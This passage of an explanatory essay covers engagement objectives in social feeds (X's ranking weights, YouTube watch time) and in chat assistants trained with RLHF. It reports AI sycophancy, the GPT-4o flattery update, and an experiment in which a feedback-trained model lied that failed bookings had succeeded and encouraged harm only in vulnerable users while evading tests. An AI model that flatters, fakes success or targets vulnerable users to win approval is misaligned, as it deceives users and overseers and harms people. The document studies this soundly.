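The formula has the same form as expected utility, with weights in place of utilities. However, the outcomes in the earlier formula were mutually exclusive, whereas a user can both like a post and reply to it. The total is still an expected value if the value of a like and a reply together equals the sum of their separate values.

Treating the formula as a user's utility function requires some strong assumptions. Every reply has the same value, whether she is thanking a friend or insulting a stranger. Scrolling past a post has zero value, even if she enjoyed reading it, unless the model also predicts how long she lingers. Anything that happens after she closes the app also has zero value.

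The weights also act as exchange rates. If a reply has a weight of 27 and a repost a weight of 1, the system will trade away fewer than 27 expected reposts for one expected reply. Someone has to choose that rate, and better prediction doesn't help with the choice, just as it didn't with the notification.

### Twitter's weights in 2023

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter kept the formula's weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusted them often, and it had already changed that file once by the time he wrote.

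CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported the version that a former Facebook data scientist, Jeff Allen, had found in the first days. In that version a like was worth half a repost, a reply 27 reposts, and a reply that the author then answered 75. Suppose the model predicts the following for two posts (the probabilities are invented):

| | Like (0.5) | Repost (1) | Reply (27) | Score |
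|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.83 |

Post B scores much higher than post A, with a fifth of the likes and half the reposts. The scores would be the same even if post A were a photograph of a friend's new baby and post B an insult to the user's home town, because the calculation doesn't include what the posts show or say.

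*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, another reading of the 2023 code, gives a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. A then scores 0.205 and B scores 0.425, so B still ranks higher. B ranks higher whenever a reply has more than five times the weight of a like.

Narayanan approved of the formula for apparently not rewarding posts that users lingered on, since he thought doing so would amplify trashy content that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. He also approved of the large negative weight on feedback such as "not interested", which let users improve their own feeds with a little effort. However, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, regardless of what the reader wanted. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because the scores only rank posts, and their effect on reach depends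 on the competition in each user's feed.

### X's weights in 2026

X withheld the weights for most of 2026. On 10 January, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the new algorithm within a week and update it every four weeks. X released the code on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Dataconomy reported that the release left out the weights and that X cited "security reasons" for the omission. The code released in May referred to the weights by name, but Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the file with their values was missing. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, noted other gaps, including the instructions given to the Grok models that label posts.

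On 13 August, X filled the most important gap in its earlier release by publishing the parameters that weight the different signals, according to the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* confirms that this version included them. X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, fearing that spammers would use them to get round those rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

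Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* and JOPR list these weights from the August code:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | about −31 |
| Mark "not interested" | about −43 |
| Mute the author | about −59 |
| Report the post | −234 |

JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. Many readers were therefore wrong to divide the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to matter. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.023 from the score, about as much as a 5% chance of a like adds.

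With the August weights, post A above would score 0.12 and post B 0.17. If the user were 0.12 percentage points more likely to mark B "not interested", A would score higher. The order of the two posts can therefore depend on how well the model predicts an event that happens once in a thousand views, and its estimates are likely to be least reliable for events this rare.

X now also predicts whether and how long a user will linger on a post, which Narayanan was glad to find it did not do in 2023. Pausing on a post has a weight of zero, but each predicted second has a weight of 0.004. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the post's score, the same as an 8% chance of a like.

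X says it has changed the reply weight to reduce ragebait. Researchers who followed 715 American users found that the feed tended to amplify posts that clashed with the users' stated values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, replied in August that this was no longer true. He said the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies brought them more of it, and that X had therefore given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. JOPR instead reads the code as adding 15 to the weight, which rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by people the user follows and who follow her back. If post A came from such a friend, its score would rise to 0.27 and it would rank above post B.

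Bier claimed that the change had greatly reduced ragebait, but Engadget's writer saw little sign of it, and X has not published a test. An angry reply still counts as much as a kind one, so X is relying on people to be kinder to their friends than to other users.

Even these weights soon went out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of successive releases by a user named Mick, reports that the weight on "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, then to −52.272 and eventually to −55.72. The first two steps are exactly 10% each, so engineers seem to have been trying round increments to see what happened, rather than re-estimating how much users mind an unwelcome post.

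### Four things a platform can maximise

Whether X "maximises replies" depends on which part of the company one means. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of objective. The paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

1. **Ranking formula.** The software calculates the predicted probability of a reply for one user and one post, and the new weight changes which posts come first.
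2. **Launch test.** For a week or two, a random group of users gets the new weight. The team compares their clicks and the number of posts they see with those of other users, along with measures of content quality, and decides whether to launch.
3. **Team goal.** The company keeps some users on the old version as a holdout group. After six to twelve months, it judges the team by the difference between this group and everyone else, for example in daily active users.
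4. **Company goal.** Executives follow totals for the whole platform, such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views that go to posts that break the rules.

An executive who says the company does not maximise engagement and a critic who has read the formula and says it does can both be honest, because the executive is describing the company's goal, which is revenue or retention, and the critic is describing the formula. Only the formula scores individual posts. The other three levels affect the feed through people, who keep or reject changes to the formula based on the results.

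Each level serves as a proxy for the one above it, but a change can improve one while worsening another. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the holdout group's after three months. A team relying on a two-week launch test could have rejected the change, even though it later raised watch time. Cunningham and colleagues do not list wellbeing among the typical metrics at any level. The closest are the quality measures, which score a post regardless of who is reading it.

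### Choosing weights to raise retention

Platforms rank by predicted engagement largely because it keeps people coming back. The workshop participants reported that users they assigned to chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and returned less often, for months or years. Published results are similar. In a Facebook experiment reported in 2018, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In experiments from 2020, semi-chronological feeds cut average time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

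These tests compare chronological order with a complete ranking system, which contains many terms besides predicted engagement. They support this general kind of ranking, but not any particular set of weights.

Ideally, a company would choose the weights that maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find them. Trying every combination is impossible, because even 15 weights with only three possible values each give more than 14 million combinations. The full formula on many platforms has hundreds of additional terms, and the weights change with the context.

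Each test also needs many users. Suppose half of all users return on a given day, and a new weight would raise this share by a tenth of a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 3.9 million users in each group, counting each user once. It must also wait months to find out whether the effect lasts, so teams can test only a few combinations of weights properly.

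The alternative is to use existing logs, which contain far more data and give more precise estimates, but those estimates may be wrong. Suppose 90% of people who often comment return the next day, compared with 60% of those who never comment. Some frequent commenters have close friends on the platform and would return anyway, so a company that treats the whole gap as the effect of commenting will give comments too much weight. It can adjust for differences it has recorded, such as age or number of friends, but not for things it hasn't, such as a quarrel or a lonely week that makes someone both comment and come back.

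Without a reliable estimate, teams rely on partial results and experience. The workshop participants generally thought that engagement is better for retention when it takes more time, effort or intention. In their view, a long comment matters more than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author matters more than a passing tap. This fits X's choice to value a copied link more than a like, although the gap between those weights also reflects how rarely people copy links. The participants may well be right, but most of the evidence is inside the companies.

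Tests on viewers also don't measure how people who write posts respond to a change in the feed. If replies count for more in the ranking, writers learn to provoke them, as publishers and political parties did after Facebook shifted its feed towards "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. The holdout group sees these provocative posts too, so comparing it with everyone else understates the effect of the change. Mick reports that X has since added labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. X says that when it ranks a labelled post, it ignores its prediction of the response the post is baiting, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this was switched on.

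Even with a perfect estimate, the company would learn only how to bring people back. The count of daily active users does not distinguish someone who returns because she enjoys the feed from someone who returns because she cannot stop checking it.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

The best-known change of this kind came in 2012, when YouTube switched from optimizing its recommendations for clicks to optimizing them for a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, who reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

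Ranking videos by expected watch time instead of clicks was meant to keep misleading videos from ranking above honest ones. In an invented example, a video with a misleading thumbnail has a 20% chance of a click, but people leave after ten seconds on average. An honest video has an 8% chance of a click, and people stay for five minutes. The misleading video ranks first by clicks, but its expected watch time is only 0.20 × 10 = 2 seconds, compared with 0.08 × 300 = 24 seconds for the honest one.

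*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one way YouTube's engineers predicted how long users would watch a video each time it was shown. They trained a model to distinguish videos that users clicked from videos they passed over, and weighted each click by the seconds watched. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks and 6,000 seconds of watching, the model learns odds of 6,000 / 980, or about 6.1. The true average is 6 seconds per showing. The two numbers are close when clicks are rare, so the odds can be used as a forecast of watch time.

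Watch time also became YouTube's company-wide goal. According to John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about corporate goals, YouTube decided in 2012 to aim for a billion hours of viewing a day and reached this in 2016. The ranking formula and the company goal were now both based on watch time, and this kind of alignment makes it easier to decide what to launch.

For users, watch time was an improvement on clicks because it measured their response to the video after they had seen what it contained, which corrects for misleading headlines. But it is biased toward longer videos. If one video explains how to fix a dripping tap in a minute and another stretches the same advice to six, the second gets six times the credit from every viewer who watches it all, even though it wastes five minutes of their time.

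### Reinforcement learning for long-term engagement

Watch time still scores one video at a time. A recommendation can also affect what the user does afterwards, for instance by introducing her to a subject she will follow for years or by boring her so that she leaves. Reinforcement learning lets a system account for these later effects.

The main technical obstacle is the number of possible screens. If a system fills ten places from 1,000 candidates, it has more than 10²³ sets to choose from and can't learn the long-term value of each. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *SlateQ*, a paper from Google, got round this by assuming that the user picks at most one item from a set and that what happens next depends only on the item she picks. The long-term value of showing a set A to a user in state s is then

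Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)

Here P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i, and Q(s, i) is the total future engagement expected if she does. The formula closely resembles X's score, but it uses a learned estimate of future engagement instead of a weight set by hand. In a live experiment on YouTube, the method produced more engagement than a system that considered only the immediate response. But under its assumptions, the formula gives no value to the effect that a screen full of alarming headlines may have on a user who opens none of them.

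*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, used reinforcement learning to choose the weights. They kept the usual models that predict each action and trained a policy to set new weights on these predictions every time a user requested more videos. They rewarded the policy for shortening the time until the user next opened the app. In live tests, the policy raised retention and the number of daily active users.

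Learning the weights from long-term results removes much of the guesswork, since the system no longer needs one fixed set for everyone. It also makes the choice of reward more important, because the policy is rewarded for any lasting change in a user that brings her back sooner. She may have discovered a love of woodworking or started opening the app whenever she feels anxious, and the policy learns to encourage either because both shorten the gap between visits.

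## Building the objective of a chat assistant

A feed scores and selects other people's posts each time a user opens the app. A chat assistant writes its own answers, and its developers apply the objective earlier, during training. When a user types a question, the assistant usually answers without scoring anything, so the objective affects its answers only through a learned tendency to answer in ways that scored well during training. The best-known way of building such an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rated higher.

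### Fitting a reward to raters' choices

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and they usually train it next on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. They fit it so that the difference between two rewards predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

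P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only differences in reward affect the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities.

Suppose two answers to a question about a business plan are equally accurate and clear, but one opens by calling the plan brilliant. If raters pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

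The gap reflects how consistently raters choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. If 99% of raters slightly prefer a tidier layout, the gap is 4.6. If only 55% notice that one answer would save the user from a ruinous loan and choose it, the gap is 0.20. The formula gets the sizes right only if people choose less consistently when less is at stake. The raters are also often paid workers whom the advice will never affect.

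### Training towards the reward

In the last step, the model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a proxy, and its scores become unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, and train the new model to maximise

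E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward of the answer y that the new model π gives to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new model's answers. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

Suppose the original model gives the flattering and the plain answer equally often, and β is 0.1. Three possible new models then compare as follows:

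| Share of flattering answers | Gain in reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 0.077 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.031 |

The objective is highest when the model flatters 88% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result to find this share directly. The method multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (The paper's β is 1/β here.) With β = 1, the trained model would flatter 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred flattery. With β = 0.05, it would flatter 98% of the time. Training can thus turn a slight majority preference among raters into almost constant flattery, even for the 45% who preferred the plain answer.

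The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it did so only 5% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would raise this to 28%. A model that never flattered would not start, because training multiplies the original probability, which is zero.

### How much raters favour agreement

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

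To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each of 15,000 Anthropic comparisons differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so 55% is a realistic figure for the example above. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

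However, an assistant should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. They used the same Anthropic collection, votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment.

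Much of this preference concerned valid claims. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and so teach it. The result depends on who the raters are, what they see and what instructions they receive.

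The evidence from Bhattacharjee and colleagues weakens that story, but the preference they found is still large enough to affect training. The overall gaps look small partly because so many comparisons were ties. When the two answers in the Anthropic data differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time, and the arithmetic above shows how much training can amplify a majority of that size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the three collections, so they could not measure how much of the preference survives training.

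Shapira and colleagues examined reward models directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on those 30–40% of prompts and fell on the others.

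Their theory predicts this split. For light training, the change in how often a model agrees with a false claim is approximately

(1/β) × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is how often the original model agrees. The sign depends entirely on the difference in average rewards. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised answers with the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had fitted to both human and AI judgments. Keeping the best of up to 32 answers made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, while other kinds became more common over the course of reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was also present before that stage began, so earlier training must contribute to it.

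The sign of the average gap also doesn't simply follow the majority of raters, because a few comparisons in which they strongly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they slightly favour it. Suppose raters favour agreement 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The nine add 0.20 each and the tenth subtracts 2.94, so the average gap is −0.11 and training reduces agreement overall.

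### User ratings, written principles and product tests

Companies combine the raters' judgments with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. As with X's ranking score, somebody has to decide how much correctness should count relative to being liked, but OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights.

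OpenAI measures whether users like ChatGPT's answers partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings cost the company nothing and come from the people the answers were meant for. But a user whose question contains a false assumption usually believes it, and may give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, though they have not tested this.

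Developers can write a principle against flattery, but training on written principles may still encourage it. They usually have another AI model judge answers by the principle, and that model needs a more detailed rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for prosocial values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

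The researchers then trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such values, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce the effect, and for 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a kindly worded principle can reward flattery, but it doesn't measure how often companies' principles do so.

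Product tests come later and work much like the launch tests for a feed. OpenAI gives a promising new version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage patterns.

User ratings and most raters' comparisons are made soon after an answer appears. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable each time. Over several weeks, though, such replies can keep the user from facing the situation, and no rating of a single answer would reflect that harm. In the earlier formula for rewards over time, rating this way sets the discount factor to zero after the current answer. Anderson and colleagues accept this for coding or summaries, where people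 can judge success at once. For advice about someone's life, they argue, the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to trace to any one reply, so developers train on the signals they have plenty of.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

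In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May describes several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

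This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on users' thumbs-up/down ratings. With all the weight on the primary signal, the flattering answer scores 0.3 lower overall. If the developers move 40% of the weight to the user ratings, the difference becomes 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02, and training favours the flattering answer.

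OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and users in the small product test seemed to like it. No evaluation required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

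The product test could hardly have served as an independent check, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same thing. If people give a thumbs-up to unwarranted praise, that error raises both the training reward and the test result.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when product tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would refine its training techniques and its models' standing instructions to steer them away from sycophancy. By August, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it uses feedback, but it did not describe the change in detail. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to rerun the training with and without the thumbs signal, and the company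 presented its diagnosis as an early assessment.

### Training on users' approval alone

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) shows what can happen when approval is the whole objective. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

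In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the simulated users could not see the failure. They tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for plans such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated the assistant well when it encouraged them. It learned to encourage such plans within a few rounds of training.

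Real users would rarely all reward answers that encourage harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model then encouraged it in that vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice, using cues in users' background information to tell the groups apart. This behaviour maximises average feedback. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and each group always rewards the kind of answer it likes, sound advice for everyone scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, encouraging everyone scores −0.96, and encouraging only the 2% scores 1. Moving from sound advice for everyone to encouraging the 2% would raise approval from 98% to 100%, which would look like an improvement in a product test.

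Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant began discouraging users from booking instead, which is harder to spot. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

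The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and so decided in advance that some would reward harm. They also call one of their settings unrealistic. The 2% result makes this weakness less serious, because the conclusion requires only that a few real users rate harmful answers highly and that the model can recognise those users. OpenAI's training also differed from the experiment's in an important way, because it combined user ratings with other signals.

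### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they optimise for

In August 2025, three months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help someone think through a question such as whether to leave a partner, without giving them the answer.

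In the same statement, OpenAI says it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This measure, retention, is as ambiguous for an assistant as for a feed. Someone may come back every day because the assistant solves her problems or because she has stopped making decisions without it. OpenAI argues that its goals match those of its users, since people who get real help will subscribe for the long term. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes advertising as one of the company's sources of income. Advertising weakens the argument, because advertisers pay to reach people whether or not the assistant has helped them.

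Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should not flatter them or try to increase their engagement or reliance. People should return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, without feeling compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants a piece of code need not learn to write it. This standard is close to the informed-preference account of wellbeing and is difficult to apply for the same reason, because developers cannot find what a user would want on reflection in any log.

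Outsiders can read these documents and test whether the assistants follow them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, a competitor of both companies, gave 14 models about 3,300 prompts written to invite undeserved agreement. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short user profile before the prompt, as an assistant with a memory might, raised the rate for every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In 2025, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles and prompts were synthetic, so these rates do not measure how often real users encounter the problem.

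Tests of this kind measure a model's behaviour, which many different objectives could have produced. Companies do not disclose the reward signals, their weights or the figures they use to decide on launches. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether each mode of an assistant is optimised for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to report whether new versions have become more affirming in the same test situations. Auditors would also need access to the launch decisions, because a company could train every version on a genuine measure of long-term benefit and then release whichever one brought the most people back the next day.

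## Estimating what is lost by optimising a proxy

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975. The adage is too vague to guide a designer, because it covers both a proxy that leaves users with 1% less than they could have had and one that leaves them worse off than no optimisation would. Simple models and experiments give a better idea of how large the loss is. In the models below, users know what is best for them and choose it, so any harm from users choosing against their own interests would add to these losses.

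### Selection on noise

Suppose a feed's score for each post equals the post's utility to the user plus a random error. Utility and error are independent, average zero and have the same variance. If a post scores 4, its expected utility is 2, because neither component is more likely than the other to account for a high score, so each contributes half on average. The post is probably good, but its score overstates its expected utility because selecting high scores favours posts with positive errors as well as useful posts.

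Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for errors of any size. If utility U and error Z are normally distributed around zero, a post with score s has an expected utility of

E[U | s] = s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(Z))

With three times as much variance in the error as in utility, the post that scores 4 has an expected utility of only 1.

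Suppose the feed picks one post out of 1,000. The post with the highest utility is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If utility and the score's error have equal variances, the post with the highest score has, in the same units, an average score of 4.58 and an average utility of 2.29. The company overestimates the benefit by a factor of two, and the user gets 29% less utility than she would with a perfect score. She is still far better off than with a random post, which has an expected utility of zero. The company can't do better with the same information, because a higher score always means a higher expected utility.

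This no longer holds when some scores contain more error than others. Suppose utility has a variance of 1, a post by an established author scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a post by a newcomer scores 4 with an error variance of 3. Their expected utilities are 1.6 and 1, so the feed puts the wrong post first. Engineers can correct this by shrinking each score according to its error variance, if they can estimate that variance.

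Rare but enormous errors are worse. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 posts in 1,000, but a fault in the logs adds 10 points to the remaining one. A post that scores 4 has a utility of almost exactly 4. A post that scores 10 almost certainly does so because of the fault, and its utility is about zero, the same as that of a post picked at random. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore puts more posts with faulty scores in the feed.

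El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the tail is long, but a short tail is reassuring only if the error is unrelated to utility. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and describes cases in which expected utility falls towards zero as the measure rises, and falls faster when the error has a shorter tail. Errors in a feed's score are probably related to utility, since the posts that provoke the most accidental or angry replies are also likely to be worse.

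### Omitted goods

An objective can also omit something the user cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several goods and a machine whose objective counts only some of them. The person is better off with more of any good, but the goods compete for limited resources, and none can fall below its minimum level.

In their example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the amounts of these four goods. The squares of the amounts cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The table shows how the amounts change from an invented starting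 point, with zero as the minimum for each good.

| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest objective | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first 8 points of improvement in the objective raise utility by 4. The last 4.1 points lower it by 5.9, leaving people worse off than before the system started. A team that tracks only the objective sees steady progress. Even a team that measured all four goods, but only early on, would find that the objective worked.

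Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system converges, every unmeasured good ends up at its minimum. If the objective counts revenue but not diversity, a system with some diversity left could still raise the objective by shifting resources from diversity to revenue, so it has not yet converged. The argument applies to any objective that always rewards more of the goods it counts, and to any method of optimisation.

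The size of the loss depends on how far the unmeasured goods can fall and how much people mind. The second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually drops below any given level. At least one unmeasured good must have a low enough minimum, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet the second condition if each good adds to utility and uses resources independently of the others, and every extra unit of a good uses at least some fixed amount of resources. By diminishing returns they mean that a good's *sensitivity*, the utility gained from slightly more of it divided by the resources it uses, falls towards zero as the person gets more of it. For example, a third hour of short videos adds little to an evening, while each further hour of lost sleep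 hurts at least as much as the one before.

The model exaggerates what a feed can do, since people eventually fall asleep. It also assumes that the system never gains by protecting an unmeasured good. If well-rested users watched more the next day, a system that maximised watch time over a month could gain by letting them sleep. The case for retention as an objective relies on such links, so it fails for any good whose loss does not make people leave.

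### Over-optimising a learned reward

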